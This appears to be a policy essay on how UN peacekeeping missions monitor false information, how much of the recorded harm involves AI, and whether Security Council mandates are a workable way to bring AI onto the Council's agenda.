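Missions get most of their detailed instructions from the UN Secretariat. The main document is the UN Department of Peace Operations' *Information Integrity in Peacekeeping Settings* (2024), a policy that took effect on 16 December 2024 and is due for review in December 2026. All peacekeeping operations must follow it, though each adapts it to its size, resources and mandate. It does not apply to special political missions such as the one in Haiti.

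A mission starts by mapping how people get their news, including radio coverage, internet access, languages, and religious or community networks. It then works through a four-step cycle.

The first is monitoring, in which communications staff follow the main media and online accounts, preferably every day, while patrols, human rights officers and local liaison assistants report what they hear in person. Online talk matters even where few people have internet access, because those who do often pass on what they read. According to Security Council Report, missions also have a UN-built platform that analyses online discussion for harmful stories and signs of coordinated fake activity.

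In the second step, analysis, staff look at who is spreading the material, how they behave and what the content is. Behaviour can reveal more than content. If many accounts post the same story in the same way, someone may be manipulating the discussion, which helps staff tell disinformation from an honest mistake. Staff also judge what harm could follow. The department lists six kinds of harm, from physical injury to damage to the mission's reputation, and gives priority to imminent threats to people.

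Missions then respond, and the department advises them to combine several methods. They can publish accurate information before a risky event, which the department calls "pre-bunking", or ask respected local figures to reject a rumour. They can also press politicians to stop an incitement campaign, report fake accounts to a social media company, protect threatened journalists or call for the prosecution of people who incite violence. They cannot order anyone to remove content. The department warns that human rights law does not allow speech to be restricted just because it is false.

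In the last step, evaluation, missions are supposed to track how widely their own messages spread and to commission independent opinion surveys. The department tells them to generally avoid machine-generated analysis of public sentiment because it can mislead, though the mission in the Congo was using AI in 2021 to learn what people thought of its work.

A working group in each mission, normally under the chief of staff, coordinates this work. Where the problem is severe, the mission appoints a dedicated adviser. At headquarters, the Information Integrity Unit studies trends across missions and checks whether they comply with the policy. Missions send their analyses to the unit, which can help them with monitoring case by case.

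AI has a small part in the policy. The department lists AI-generated content among disinformation tactics, along with fake accounts, sham news sites and web addresses that imitate real ones. A mission would handle a deepfake through the same cycle as a forged letter.

### What a mandate adds to the policy

Under the department's policy, a mandate's silence "does not preclude missions from addressing" misinformation, disinformation and hate speech. They may do so as part of understanding their surroundings, reducing risks to their security and carrying out their other work. The Council is also not the only source of authority. In June 2022 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a framework to address false information and for steps to track its sources. UN guidance has required all peace operations to monitor and mitigate hate speech since 2020, three years before resolution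 2686.

If a mission can do all this anyway, wording in its mandate probably adds little to daily monitoring. A mission would be failing at basic security if it ignored a rumour about its own patrols because the Council had not mentioned rumours. The shift from "disinformation" to "false and falsified information" seems unlikely to have changed what staff in South Sudan read each morning.

The mandate matters more when the mission deals with people outside the UN, because the department's policy binds only UN personnel. The department cannot use it to call on an army or a rebel group to stop lying about peacekeepers, as the Council did for South Sudan in 2024 and 2025. The Council's call was weak and carried no penalty, but the mission's leaders could cite it in meetings with those responsible. When the Council dropped the call in 2026, it removed the one element the Secretariat could not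 supply itself.

Explicit wording also helps when a government objects. In resolution 2820, the Council reminds South Sudan's transitional government that UNMISS needs no prior permission "to undertake its mandated tasks". If officials complain that UN staff are investigating who is behind inflammatory posts, the mission can point to the paragraph in which the Council told it to investigate. A mission relying on the policy alone would have to argue that the work follows from another task, and the host government could dispute that.

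The policy also comes with no staff, and the department acknowledges that not every mission has all the roles it describes. According to Security Council Report, UNMISS had 8,989 of its authorised 17,000 soldiers in April 2026, and budget cuts had already limited its human rights monitoring. Work that the Council has named is easier to defend when money is short. When the Council renewed MINUSCA in late 2025, it ranked the mission's tasks and asked the Secretary-General to allocate the budget accordingly, according to a UN summary of the meeting.

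A task named in a mandate may still not be a priority. In resolution 2820, the UN Security Council gives priority to protecting civilians and helping aid get through. It lists monitoring false information under human rights reporting. The mission is to maintain the "important role" of that reporting with whatever resources remain.

Finally, a mandate influences what the Council hears. The Secretary-General must report on UNMISS every 90 days and cover the mission's monitoring of human rights abuses, the part of the mandate that now includes false information, so incidents the mission investigates have a regular way to reach Council members. Where only the policy applies, missions send their analyses to headquarters, and the Secretariat has more freedom to decide what to pass on.

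Missions can respond to a deepfake even if their mandates do not mention AI. But the Council has not asked them, in any text discussed so far, to record whether the false material they find was made with AI, so its members cannot count on learning this from the reports they receive.

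## The harm that missions have recorded, and AI's part in it

Missions have linked false information to blocked patrols, threats of rape and fatal attacks. In the best-described cases, people spread forged letters, mislabelled photographs and rumours, and the accounts contain no evidence that anyone used AI. But most of these cases happened before convincing fake video became easy to make, so they are a poor guide to how AI might be used next.

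### What peacekeepers said in surveys

In early 2022 the UN Department of Peace Operations surveyed peacekeepers across all its missions. *Disinformation against UN Peacekeeping Operations* (Trithart 2022), an International Peace Institute paper, reports the main results. Of the respondents, 43% said false information about peacekeepers was common or very common, and 26% said it was rare or very rare. In addition, 41% said it critically or severely impeded the mission's mandate, and 45% said it had an equally serious effect on peacekeepers' safety.

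The department ran another survey in 2025. Miyashita and Sundelin report in *Weapons of war* that 68% of respondents saw a moderate to severe effect on their work and 76% saw one on their safety. Both writers work for the department, and Miyashita leads its Information Integrity Unit.

| Effect of false information on | 2022: critical or severe | 2022: minor or none | 2022: all other answers | 2025: moderate to severe |
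|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions' work | 41% | 29% | 30% | 68% |
| Peacekeepers' safety | 45% | 25% | 30% | 76% |

The published percentages may overstate the rise, because the 2025 figures include people who called the effect moderate and the 2022 figures do not. About 30% of respondents in 2022 chose neither the most serious answers nor the mildest. If all of them meant something like "moderate", the comparable figures for 2022 would be 71% and 75%, almost the same as in 2025. If some of them had no opinion, there was a rise, but a smaller one than published.

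None of these accounts says how many people answered the survey or what share did not. Peacekeepers who had trouble with false information may have been more likely to reply. According to The New Arab, Guterres told the Council in July 2022 that nearly half of all UN peacekeepers felt severe effects, but the survey supports this only for those who took part.

UN Peacekeeping reports that 44% of respondents from the four largest missions in the 2025 survey thought false information was becoming more common. It also says that nearly all missions perceived an increase, but doesn't explain how it determined each mission's view from individual answers.

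The published figures also do not separate AI-generated material from the rest, and a survey of this kind probably could not do so. A soldier who saw a crowd block the road usually does not know how the message that angered the crowd was made.

### From false claims to harm

In 2020 an online campaign in the Central African Republic falsely accused four UN mission staff of trafficking weapons to armed groups. The campaigners called them "genocidal mercenaries" and urged violence against the mission. According to Trithart, who cites a UN panel of experts, an adviser at the country's foreign ministry helped coordinate the campaign, and government officials gave it legitimacy by meeting several of its leaders. The mission therefore faced a campaign aided from inside the government whose consent it needed. Trithart does not report an attack on the four, so the recorded harm is the threat to them.

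Campaigners in the Central African Republic and Mali used simple methods. They circulated fake letters from mission leaders, and photographs and videos with false captions. Putting a new caption on an old photograph doesn't require AI, and the result can be persuasive.

The campaigns were organised and funded. False claims about peacekeepers increased in both countries when mercenaries from Russia's Wagner Group arrived, in 2018 and 2021 respectively. Researchers whom Trithart cites traced much of the material to local organisations and media outlets with financial ties to Russia, which also votes on the missions' mandates. Mali's government itself became a major source of disinformation.

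In July 2022, Guterres told the Council about a forged letter in Mali alleging that peacekeepers were collaborating with armed groups. The letter "went viral on WhatsApp" and national media then picked it up, according to an Associated Press report on the website LatestLY. Guterres said that it stirred up hostility towards the peacekeepers and made it harder for them to protect civilians. The media coverage probably mattered a lot, since only about 10% of Malians used social media that year and most people got their news from the radio. The only evidence for the harm is Guterres's account. In the reported remarks, he did not attribute the forgery to AI, and it could have been made with a word processor.

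The role of false information in the anti-UN protests in the eastern Congo that same month is harder to determine. UN Peacekeeping cites the protests as an example of the effects of false information, but says only that growing hostility to the mission "coincided" with the violence. Civilians and peacekeepers died, and security risks kept around 400 UN vehicles off the road. Trithart attributes the protests mainly to widespread anger that the mission had failed to protect civilians. The anger grew when peacekeepers opened fire at a border post and killed two Congolese. False claims may have made things worse, but the deaths should not all be counted as harm from disinformation.

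UN Peacekeeping's example from Lebanon has a similar weakness. A disinformation campaign preceded an attack in Aqibiyah in December 2022 that killed one peacekeeper and injured three. The order of events suggests a connection but does not establish one.

The evidence is better for some older rumours in the Congo that outsiders had invented or deliberately introduced Ebola. According to Trithart, Fondation Hirondelle and its research partners found in 2019 that more than 85% of respondents in North Kivu had heard that someone fabricated the disease for profit or to destabilise the region, and around a third believed it. Such rumours sometimes led to violence against the UN, including the looting of a MONUSCO office in 2019, several years before generative AI was widely available.

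M23 launched an offensive in the eastern Congo in January 2025, and an online disinformation campaign followed. At its height, people threatened women peacekeepers with rape and other sexual violence, according to Miyashita and Sundelin. The threats restricted the women's movements and made it harder for them to restore security for Congolese communities. Miyashita and Sundelin do not describe the false claims, identify who made the threats or mention AI. Anyone with a phone could use generative AI by then, so it could have played a part, but their account gives no reason to think it did.

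Disinformation added to the mission's problems during the offensive but was not the main one. Global Issues' *DR Congo crisis* (2025) reports that the mission's head, Bintou Keita, said in February 2025 that M23's occupation of North Kivu had "severely constrained" the mission's ability to protect civilians, and that false claims about the peacekeepers' role had made matters worse.

The most direct link to civilians comes from Lubero territory, also in North Kivu, where violence since 2024 has killed many people and displaced many more. Abdourahamane Ganda, the head of MONUSCO's office in Beni, said that when the mission tried to deploy to the town of Manguredjipa, false rumours that it was colluding with armed groups made residents hostile. As a result, peacekeepers could not reach some of the threatened areas, and civilians there remained exposed to attack. Nobody can know how many attacks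 the peacekeepers would have prevented. Ganda did not connect the rumours with AI.

Peacekeepers in all these places faced much the same accusation, that they secretly helped armed groups. It is believable to people who have watched a mission fail to stop massacres, or who know of real misconduct by peacekeepers, such as sexual abuse or smuggling. It also spreads easily without the internet. The spokesperson for the UN force in Abyei told Miyashita and Sundelin that false information and hate speech spread there through markets, churches and community leaders.

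These cases are probably not representative of all the harm. Trithart found in 2022 that missions concentrated on disinformation about the UN itself, while separate human rights teams dealt with hate speech. Missions were therefore less likely to record a false story as disinformation if it set two villages against each other without mentioning peacekeepers, even if it led to more deaths.

### How much of this is an AI harm?

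Some publications have gone much further. ADF (2024), a military magazine that US Africa Command publishes, reported that AI-generated fake news frequently targets peacekeepers. Its evidence was a survey in which 70% of peacekeepers said that misinformation and disinformation had seriously disrupted their work. *Report shows AI has a negative influence on UN peacekeeping* (2024), from the advocacy group SecurityWomen, cited a similar figure and a report's warning that AI-powered disinformation was "already endangering UN peace and humanitarian operations".

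The survey figure covers false information of every kind, so it does not support a claim about AI. It is also higher than either of the department's own figures for the effect on missions' work.

There is a better reason to suspect that AI's part is larger than the recorded cases show. Melissa Fleming, the UN's communications chief, told Council members that generative AI leaves few traces, so journalists, fact-checkers and police struggle to recognise its output. Some AI companies embed a hidden mark in the files their systems produce, but the UN Department of Peace Operations' *The Use of AI-Generated Audiovisual Content* (2026) warns that anyone can remove it. A file without a mark may therefore still be AI-generated. A mission could easily have recorded a cloned voice message as an ordinary rumour.

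The war in Ukraine shows that investigators can find AI-generated fakes when many of them are looking. In November 2026, the Financial Times reported that Russian military units have used AI-generated videos to fake the capture of towns they do not control (cited in The New Voice of Ukraine, *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine*, 2026). The news agency AFP had already documented AI-generated videos of deserting soldiers. A screenshot published by GADMO, a fact-checking network for Germany and Austria, shows the logo of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, on one of those videos.

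These cases show that AI-generated video is already part of a major war, though they are not cases of harm to a peacekeeping mission, because the UN has none in Ukraine. Similar videos in the Congo or South Sudan would probably receive less scrutiny, since social media companies and others devote fewer resources to countering false information in Africa, especially in local languages. They would also have a smaller online audience. In January 2022 about 5% of people in the Congo and 3% in the Central African Republic used social media, though the numbers were rising quickly.

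AI can also help to spread a falsehood that a person wrote. Facebook and YouTube use machine learning to choose what to show each user, and posts that make people angry may spread further. Counting this as AI harm would make AI's share much larger, because it would include some campaigns from before 2022 that used no generated content. Even then, AI would not explain the spread of falsehoods that people forward to one another on WhatsApp or pass on by word of mouth. Trithart names social media as one of four main reasons false claims about missions spread, along with a lack of reliable news, anger at foreign intervention and rumours about COVID-19. He does not measure how much the platforms' algorithms contributed.

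The difference matters when deciding what to regulate. Restricting voice-cloning software would not stop Facebook from showing a million people a lie that a person wrote, and a cloned voice could still circulate on WhatsApp if Facebook changed its ranking. Miyashita and Sundelin are worried about another cause, the decision by many platforms to relax their rules on hate speech and false information, which affects human and AI-generated posts alike.

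On this evidence, AI-generated content accounts for little, and possibly none, of the harm that missions have documented. Ranking algorithms probably contributed more, but nobody in these accounts has measured how much. However, most of the cases date from 2019 to 2023, and the two later ones, both from the Congo, include few details about the false material.

It is also unclear how much difference better fakes would make. People believed a forged letter in Mali and a rumour around Manguredjipa because they already distrusted the mission, so a more realistic forgery might have added little. The volume of false material is a stronger reason to worry. Missions already struggle with how much there is and how fast it spreads, and AI would let a small group produce far more, including in languages that few UN staff speak. Cloned voices could also be unusually effective where people rely on radio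 and voice messages.

### Drones and cyberattacks

Ulisses de Mesquita Gomes, force commander of the UN mission in the Congo, said in Global Issues' *UN peacekeeping challenged as conflicts and ceasefires grow more complex* (2025) that armed groups in the east of the country have used ordinary commercial drones for reconnaissance and encrypted messaging apps to coordinate. Neither requires AI. A person can fly a small drone by remote control and watch its camera feed on a phone.

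The drone attack that killed six peacekeepers at Kadugli in December 2025 did far more direct harm than any of the disinformation cases, but AI's role in it is unproven. An attacker can steer an armed drone by hand or program it with coordinates, and a fixed base is an easy target for either method. To establish that AI was involved, investigators would need the aircraft's guidance system or evidence of how the attackers chose their target. Without either, counting the attack as an AI harm as well as a drone harm would be a guess.

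Diplomats often group these dangers together. At a Council meeting with force commanders in 2023, Gabon's representative listed autonomous weapons in the hands of armed groups, cyberwarfare, drones and malicious uses of AI among the threats undermining peacekeeping, but she did not describe an incident involving any of them, according to the United Nations' *Protecting Civilians Must Be Overarching Priority in Mandate Implementation*.

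Cyberattacks are the least documented of these threats to missions, and they would also be the hardest to attribute to AI. When a mission loses data to a fraudulent email, the email itself doesn't show whether a language model wrote it, because a competent person could have written the same one.

### Missions' own use of AI

The evidence that missions use AI themselves is firmer. Those in Mali and the Congo were already doing so in 2021. Missions now analyse online discussion with a UN-built platform, Monitoring and Analysis of the Information Environment, which also relies on AI. It collects material from X, Facebook, YouTube and radio stations. Alejandro Murillo, an intern in the Information Integrity Unit, described the platform while it was still in development.

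Missions also use Talkwalker, a commercial tool that can produce daily reports on posts that mention them. The mission in Mali tested "radio mining" to monitor community radio. Trithart thought this could help, but it raised questions about privacy. Missions otherwise largely lacked the capacity to monitor local-language stations.

Murillo gives no figures for the platform's accuracy. The platform might miss a dangerous rumour, perhaps because it is in a language the AI handles badly, or mark fair criticism as disinformation. Trithart found that some UN staff already called any negative opinion of the UN disinformation, and an AI tool that learned from their judgments could repeat the error on a much larger scale. One official he interviewed made a sensible distinction between calling the mission incompetent, which people may do, and accusing it of trafficking weapons, which needs a strong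 response.

The platform is also limited by the sources it monitors. In Mali, it might not have found the forged letter until the letter had spread from WhatsApp to the national media, by which time much of the damage was done. Missions follow WhatsApp mainly through local staff who belong to the right groups, and they learn about rumours in markets by talking to people. Software cannot easily replace those staff or those conversations.

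Missions also need people who can interpret what the software finds. In 2022 mission leaders might receive regular counts of hostile posts with little explanation of who wrote them or why. Military information officers in remote areas often had no internet outside the office, and their office computers blocked social media. In a 2021 UN survey, almost half of senior mission leaders said they lacked the tools to respond to false information. Better software would help with that, but leaders could not learn why people were angry from more counts of posts.

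At the 2023 meeting, the force commander in South Sudan, Mohan Subramanian, told the Council that most missions shared a data platform that improved early warning, and that AI could help forecast conflict. His counterpart in the Congo said tools such as AI were important for protecting peacekeepers. Switzerland had asked how missions could use AI against disinformation while minimising its risks. The UN's summary of the meeting gives no figures from either commander on how many attacks such tools had predicted or how often they had raised false alarms. Subramanian acknowledged that the effect of conflict prevention in general is hard to assess.

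The UN has more detailed rules for the images and sound that missions produce. Under a UN Department of Peace Operations procedure that took effect on 1 June 2026, peacekeeping staff may not create AI-generated pictures, video or audio that people could mistake for the real thing, except for internal training material. They may use AI-generated cartoons and other obviously artificial illustrations if they label them, but need permission from the head of mission when the subject is sensitive, such as violence or displacement. They may also use AI to correct colours or reduce noise in a genuine recording.

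A mission that publishes a realistic fake, even for a good purpose, gives its opponents a reason to dismiss its genuine photographs. The department therefore tells staff not to use material when it is unclear whether viewers would take it as real. It also forbids them to use AI to disguise people in documentary footage, and tells them to protect identities through distance, lighting or silhouette instead.

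The procedure does not cover AI that analyses data, so it does not apply to the monitoring platform. It bars staff from reposting realistic AI-generated content on social media in their official capacity. Read literally, this would prevent a mission from reposting a deepfake of its own commander, even to expose it as false.

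## The view that mandates are the most workable way to bring AI to the Council

Governments that want the Council to deal with AI could press for a new agenda item or body, or they could work through what the Council already does, including its mandates. The fullest arguments for the second approach are in Security Council Report's March 2026 study of technology and *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict: Aware but Unwired*, published in September 2026 by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Both organisations want the Council to consider AI in its mandates and in other work, such as monitoring sanctions. Mandates offer ready opportunities to raise the subject because they have fixed renewal dates and regular reports.

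### Why start from existing work

Security Council Report found the Council's engagement with technology "limited, fragmented, and politically contested". Various UN bodies each deal with one technology or sector, so Council members have no single source of analysis, and the permanent members disagree about what the Council should do. Security Council Report sees the question as "less whether these issues belong on the Council's agenda than how" members can address them in their existing work on particular subjects and countries.

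The case for using mandates begins with the permanent members' disagreement over AI. The Center on International Cooperation argues that a new agenda item or dedicated body would need more consensus among them than now exists. They do attend meetings on AI. But when France convened one on the most advanced systems in September 2026, the White House science adviser warned that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

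The point about agenda items is slightly overstated. Adding an item to the Council's agenda is a procedural matter, so it needs nine votes and can't be vetoed, but a permanent member could still veto any resolution that followed. Members already debate AI under the broad item "maintenance of international peace and security", so a separate item would add little unless they could also agree on texts.

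The permanent members agree more about protecting missions and civilians. France, the United Kingdom and the United States generally favour a broader approach to protection, while China and Russia stress sovereignty and limits on mandates. But Security Council Report sees a lasting "basic consensus" on the importance of protecting civilians, particularly in peacekeeping. A government that doubts AI belongs on the Council's agenda can still want its soldiers protected from drones like those used to attack peacekeepers with explosives in the Congo in February 2024. However, it may object to particular wording, as the United States did over misinformation.

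Supporters also expect to reuse agreed language, either by copying a phrase from one mandate into another or by adapting it to cover a related danger. Copying is easier, because a member that accepted the original phrase can reasonably say it never agreed to the broader one.

Finally, missions could supply evidence of how AI affects the conflicts the Council deals with. Council members hear general warnings about AI from experts and company executives but have very little information about these effects. A mission that recorded AI-generated incitement and what happened afterwards would give them something specific to discuss.

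### Proposals for adapting the Council's tools

Security Council Report's main proposal is an informal expert group on technology, peace and security. Diplomats from Council members would hear from UN staff, outside researchers and companies, often shortly before a mandate came up for renewal. They would not negotiate texts, but the chairs could circulate a non-binding summary.

The model for a technology group is the group on the protection of civilians, which the United Kingdom started in 2009 without a resolution or presidential statement. It meets mainly before mandate renewals, and Security Council Report credits it with helping to bring protection concerns into Council texts more consistently. A technology group could also examine incidents that span several areas of the Council's work. For example, a cyberattack on a power grid might endanger civilians, disrupt a mission and involve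 a group under sanctions. Each existing expert group looks at only part of such an incident.

The second proposal is for the UN Secretariat to compile an aide-memoire, a reference document where diplomats could find wording on technology that members had already accepted. The UN's humanitarian office first compiled one on the protection of civilians in 2002, at the Council's request. Security Council Report's preliminary version of the technology aide-memoire has no wording on AI, however, so the first drafter to propose a clause on it would have little agreed wording to draw on.

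Security Council Report also suggests that a few members make voluntary commitments to raise technology during their presidencies and include it, where relevant, in the texts they draft. Ireland, Kenya and Mexico made similar commitments on women, peace and security in 2021. More than 20 current and former members have since endorsed those commitments but carried them out unevenly.

The Center on International Cooperation organises its case around five gaps:

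- The Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI risks.
- Members do not consistently consider AI when they deal with particular countries.
- Existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for harm involving AI.
- It is unclear how AI bears on the finding of a threat to the peace under Article 39.
- The Council lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, including prevention, mediation and peace operations.

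Its recommendations broadly match these gaps. They include recurring briefings on AI, attention to AI in analysis of each country, and greater use of expert bodies to monitor violations that involve technology.

A mandate clause would help most with the second gap, because it would bring AI into the Council's discussion of a particular country. The mission's reports might also give members some of the expertise they lack. But a mission has no special ability to trace an anonymous deepfake to its maker, and a clause about monitoring would not settle what counts as a threat to the peace.

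The Center thinks the Council mostly has the machinery it needs but lacks "the political will to retool it". This weakens the case for adaptation somewhat, since changing a mandate also takes political will. But a mandate has the advantage of requiring members to agree on a much smaller change.

### Support from governments

According to Security Council Report, Slovenia, then an elected member, argued in December 2024 that the Council should respond to AI risks within its existing mandates and its work on particular countries and subjects. At the AI debate in September 2025, Guyana suggested using AI to monitor false information, assess risks to peacekeepers and track ceasefire violations. Denmark also saw uses for AI in countering misinformation and monitoring ceasefires remotely.

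Burundi made the most direct request, asking for an AI dimension in conflict analysis and in the mandates of peace operations. It was not a Council member, so it could not draft or vote on such a mandate. Guyana and Denmark, which could vote, talked mainly about AI as a tool. Their statements suggest that they support using AI in missions, but not necessarily that they support asking missions to investigate AI harm.

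On 31 December 2025, Slovenia ended its Council term by issuing a joint statement on AI with Denmark, France and Greece. The four promised to "remain seized of the implications of AI" for the Council's responsibilities but took no position on how AI should be governed. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington research organisation, thinks this ambiguity "opens a door", because interested members can monitor AI's effects on security without first settling which UN body has jurisdiction. However, only four of the Council's 15 members signed, and France was the only permanent member to do so.

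Earlier work also looked for a less controversial starting point. *Science at the UNSC Report 2* (2024), from the Global Governance Centre in Geneva, examined possible entry points for digital technology at the Council and recommended building carefully on existing points of consensus.

### How a clause could spread

Proposals from Security Council Report and the Center on International Cooperation suggest how a clause in a single mandate could lead to a wider practice, though neither organization sets out the full path. France, which must secure a new Congo mandate by 20 December 2026, could for example propose asking MONUSCO to report on AI-generated material that endangers civilians or peacekeepers. France is a plausible country to start with because it drafts this mandate and signed the joint statement on AI.

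The United States might oppose the clause because it prefers shorter mandates and opposes centralised approaches to AI governance. Russia could object that AI as a theme lies outside the Council's role, and the Congolese government could resist closer scrutiny of online speech in its territory. Any of them could get the clause removed without defeating the resolution, because with the deadline near, France would probably drop a clause that put the vote at risk.

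A clause encouraging a mission to use AI would be easier to pass. The Center on International Cooperation expects permanent members that are developing military AI to resist its regulation, but thinks the use of AI in prevention and peace operations may be a less contested place to begin. Such a clause, like the existing one on technology for UNMISS, might improve the mission's work, but the mission would then report on its own software, and Council members would learn little about AI harm.

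If France obtained a clause on harm, MONUSCO would have to find relevant cases and the Secretary-General would have to include them in his reports. No Council member can veto a paragraph in a report. The more likely obstacles are practical. AI-generated material is hard to identify, and an understaffed mission may not try very hard. The Secretariat could also leave out an incident it considered too uncertain or too sensitive.

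In urgent cases, the Secretariat can ask to brief Council members under "any other business" in their closed consultations, without waiting for the next quarterly report. It did so in October 2023 about the difficult withdrawal from Mali. Security Council Report suggests using this option for online incitement campaigns against peacekeepers, or for attacks on missions by swarms of AI-enabled drones.

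The clause would next have to appear in other mandates, each with its own penholder, negotiations and vote. The expert group and the aide-memoire would be most useful at this stage. Diplomats could hear about MONUSCO's experience before they discussed the next mission, and they would already have the accepted wording. Members that had made voluntary commitments could include the clause in their own drafts.

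The United States could stop the clause from reaching South Sudan or Abyei by leaving it out of its drafts. It could also spread a clause quickly, as it did in 2025 with "false and falsified information". Each mission that closes leaves one fewer mandate in which to repeat the wording.

Once several mandates included the clause, members could propose a general text in which the Council asks all missions to report on AI-generated incitement, or recognises AI as a danger to civilians in armed conflict. A single permanent member could veto the text if it were a resolution, and any Council member could block it if it were a presidential statement.

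The negotiations over the Council's October 2024 presidential statement on scientific developments weaken the case for this view. According to Security Council Report, early drafts referred to taking science into account in peace operations, early warning and conflict prevention, but negotiators removed this passage at one member's request. They also cut language encouraging the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in his reports on particular countries. The final text is a general promise to consider such advances "more systematically, where appropriate". At the meeting where the Council adopted the statement, which Switzerland organised, Russia said the Council should not encroach on the General Assembly's special committee on peacekeeping.

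Security Council Report concludes that members agree more easily on general language about technology than on practical steps. Supporters of the mandate route expect the reverse, with practical steps in missions coming first and leading to general recognition. They could reply that the deleted passages would have applied to every mission, whereas a mandate clause would respond to one mission's needs, as the 2013 clause on surveillance drones did. This reply is reasonable, but it better explains how a first clause might pass than how a general text would follow.

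Negotiations on familiar subjects can be difficult too. In September 2026 the Council was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that talks had been tense over the statement's language on new technology and over which groups to name.

In the last stage, Council members would routinely receive briefings on AI and consider it before renewing mandates. An informal expert group needs no Council decision, so no member can veto it, though members can stay away. This stage can start before the others are finished, and an expert group first met in November 2026.

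The process would be slow. A clause adopted in December 2026 would produce its first reports in 2027, and a general text based on several missions' experience would be unlikely before 2028. The Stimson Center has said that these technologies "evolve faster than diplomatic consensus can form". This timeline leaves open whether mandate wording has ever led to wider Council action in this way.

### Wider AI risks in these proposals

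Supporters of this approach mostly want the Council to handle conflicts better. Security Council Report mentions biological weapons and loss of control over AI, but none of its ten recommendations is specifically about either. Its expert group could look ahead to new dangers, and the examples it gives are military uses of quantum computing, neurotechnology and advanced robotics.

The Center on International Cooperation comes closer to addressing wider AI risks when it asks how AI relates to Article 39, under which the Council could find that a danger outside any mission's area threatens the peace. But it frames the problem as "AI-enabled conflict", and its examples include targeting, disinformation, cyber operations and sanctions evasion.

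By contrast, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the main threats when he addressed the Council's September 2026 meeting, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Morocco had made a proposal closer to these concerns a year earlier, suggesting that the Council consider an approach to AI in the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups similar to resolution 1540, which requires all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from such groups. Such an approach would place duties on all governments without going through a mission's mandate.

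## The view that mandates would confine AI to conflict zones

If the Council took up AI mainly through mandates, its members might come to think of AI as a problem of fake videos and armed groups' drones, and never get to the wider risks that Bengio described. Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, but it can be built from four claims. UN officials, governments and researchers have made some of these claims, or supplied evidence for them, mostly without AI in mind.

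### Missions do not go where advanced AI is built

A mandate covers a limited territory for a limited time and depends on consent. The companies that develop the most capable AI systems are mostly in the United States and China. Both countries can veto any mission and would hardly consent to one at home, so no mission will inspect a data centre in California.

Missions also cover less territory than they used to. Security Council Report's *Mapping the Gap* (2026) counts 16 peacekeeping operations that the Council has explicitly told to protect civilians since 1999. Five still operate. The Council has not created a peacekeeping operation since 2014, and a UN cash shortage has forced the remaining operations to cut spending by 15% and send home a quarter of their soldiers and police.

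Host governments can end a mission quickly. The Council closed the mission in Mali two weeks after the country's foreign minister demanded it in June 2023, and closed its political mission in Sudan later that year at the authorities' request, even though a civil war had begun. A permanent member that wants a mission to end also has an advantage, because the mandate lapses unless members agree to renew it. The Council has also authorised non-UN forces for Haiti and Gaza, and the UN's policy on false information would not bind them.

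Security Council Report documents these limits but does not conclude that mandates are a poor way to deal with AI. Supporters of mandates can reply that a mission can see how people use a system without being where it was built. If an armed group in Ituri used an American company's voice-cloning software to incite killings, MONUSCO could report it, and Council members could raise it with the company or with Washington. This is a good reply for harms that appear in a mission's area, but it does not address a dangerous system that nobody has yet used there or an accident in a distant laboratory.

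### The agenda item influences what counts as evidence

The way people describe a problem affects which facts they look for, whom they ask and which remedies they consider. Social scientists call this framing. If the Council describes AI as a source of lies about peacekeepers, missions will collect examples of those lies. They will have no reason to ask whether a company tested its model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and no staff who could judge the answer.

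Article 36 (2020), a British organisation that works on harm caused by weapons, found that the Council's discussion of protecting civilians was similarly narrow. States concentrated on physical protection and compliance with the law, and paid less attention to prevention and longer-term harm. This focus suits advanced AI poorly, because work on its wider risks mainly aims to prevent harm that has not yet happened.

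In 2025, the Secretary-General's annual report on protecting civilians included a separate section on new technologies for the first time. According to Security Council Report, the section covers AI that helps choose targets, digital attacks on essential services, and harmful information online. These are all serious problems about how people fight wars.

A frame can last because of path dependence, which means that an early choice makes some later choices easier than others. One cause is the Council's habit of reusing agreed language. Another is probably the UN humanitarian office's aide-memoire on protecting civilians, which sorts accepted wording by theme and sub-topic. A diplomat can quickly find a phrase on a subject that has a heading there, but has to negotiate new wording on one that does not. The office updated the aide-memoire in February 2024, for the first time since 2018, according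 to Security Council Report's *May 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024).

### The example of hunger

The Council's work on hunger shows both effects. In resolution 2417 of May 2018, it addressed the link between armed conflict and food insecurity and condemned the starvation of civilians as a method of warfare. It also asked the Secretary-General to report on the resolution in his annual briefing on protecting civilians, according to Security Council Report's *May 2019 Monthly Forecast* (2019). The Council therefore took up hunger as something that warring parties inflict on civilians.

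That frame leaves out more than half of the people who face acute hunger. In 2024, over 295 million people in 53 countries and territories faced it. Conflict was the main cause in 20 of these places, which accounted for nearly 140 million of those people. The limit is sensible for hunger, since few governments want the Security Council to manage droughts. It would be less sensible for AI, because some of the wider risks could threaten international peace even without a war.

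The original choice constrained members who later tried to extend the arrangement. Under the resolution, the UN humanitarian office alerts the Council when conflict threatens to cause famine, and Security Council Report counted nine alerts by May 2026. Council members met about all of them. But some African members opposed formal meetings on countries not already on the Council's agenda, so members discussed the alerts covering Burkina Faso and the Ethiopian region of Tigray informally. In March 2021 the United States proposed a presidential statement that would have required reports twice a year. It failed, partly because China, India and Russia said existing reporting was sufficient. Negotiators removed a similar provision from another American draft in 2023.

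The Council's work on hunger has also grown. Members held six high-level debates on the subject between 2021 and 2025, and at the last one speakers also discussed climate change, markets and sanctions. In 2026 members began monthly expert meetings on countries that UN food agencies consider hunger hotspots. These meetings cover only countries on the Council's agenda, which included ten of the 16 hotspots in the agencies' most recent outlook. So over eight years the Council has discussed hunger in war more often and in more detail, but has hardly discussed hunger outside war. If AI followed the same course, by the mid-2030s the Council might have excellent reports on deepfakes but nothing on the safety of the most advanced systems.

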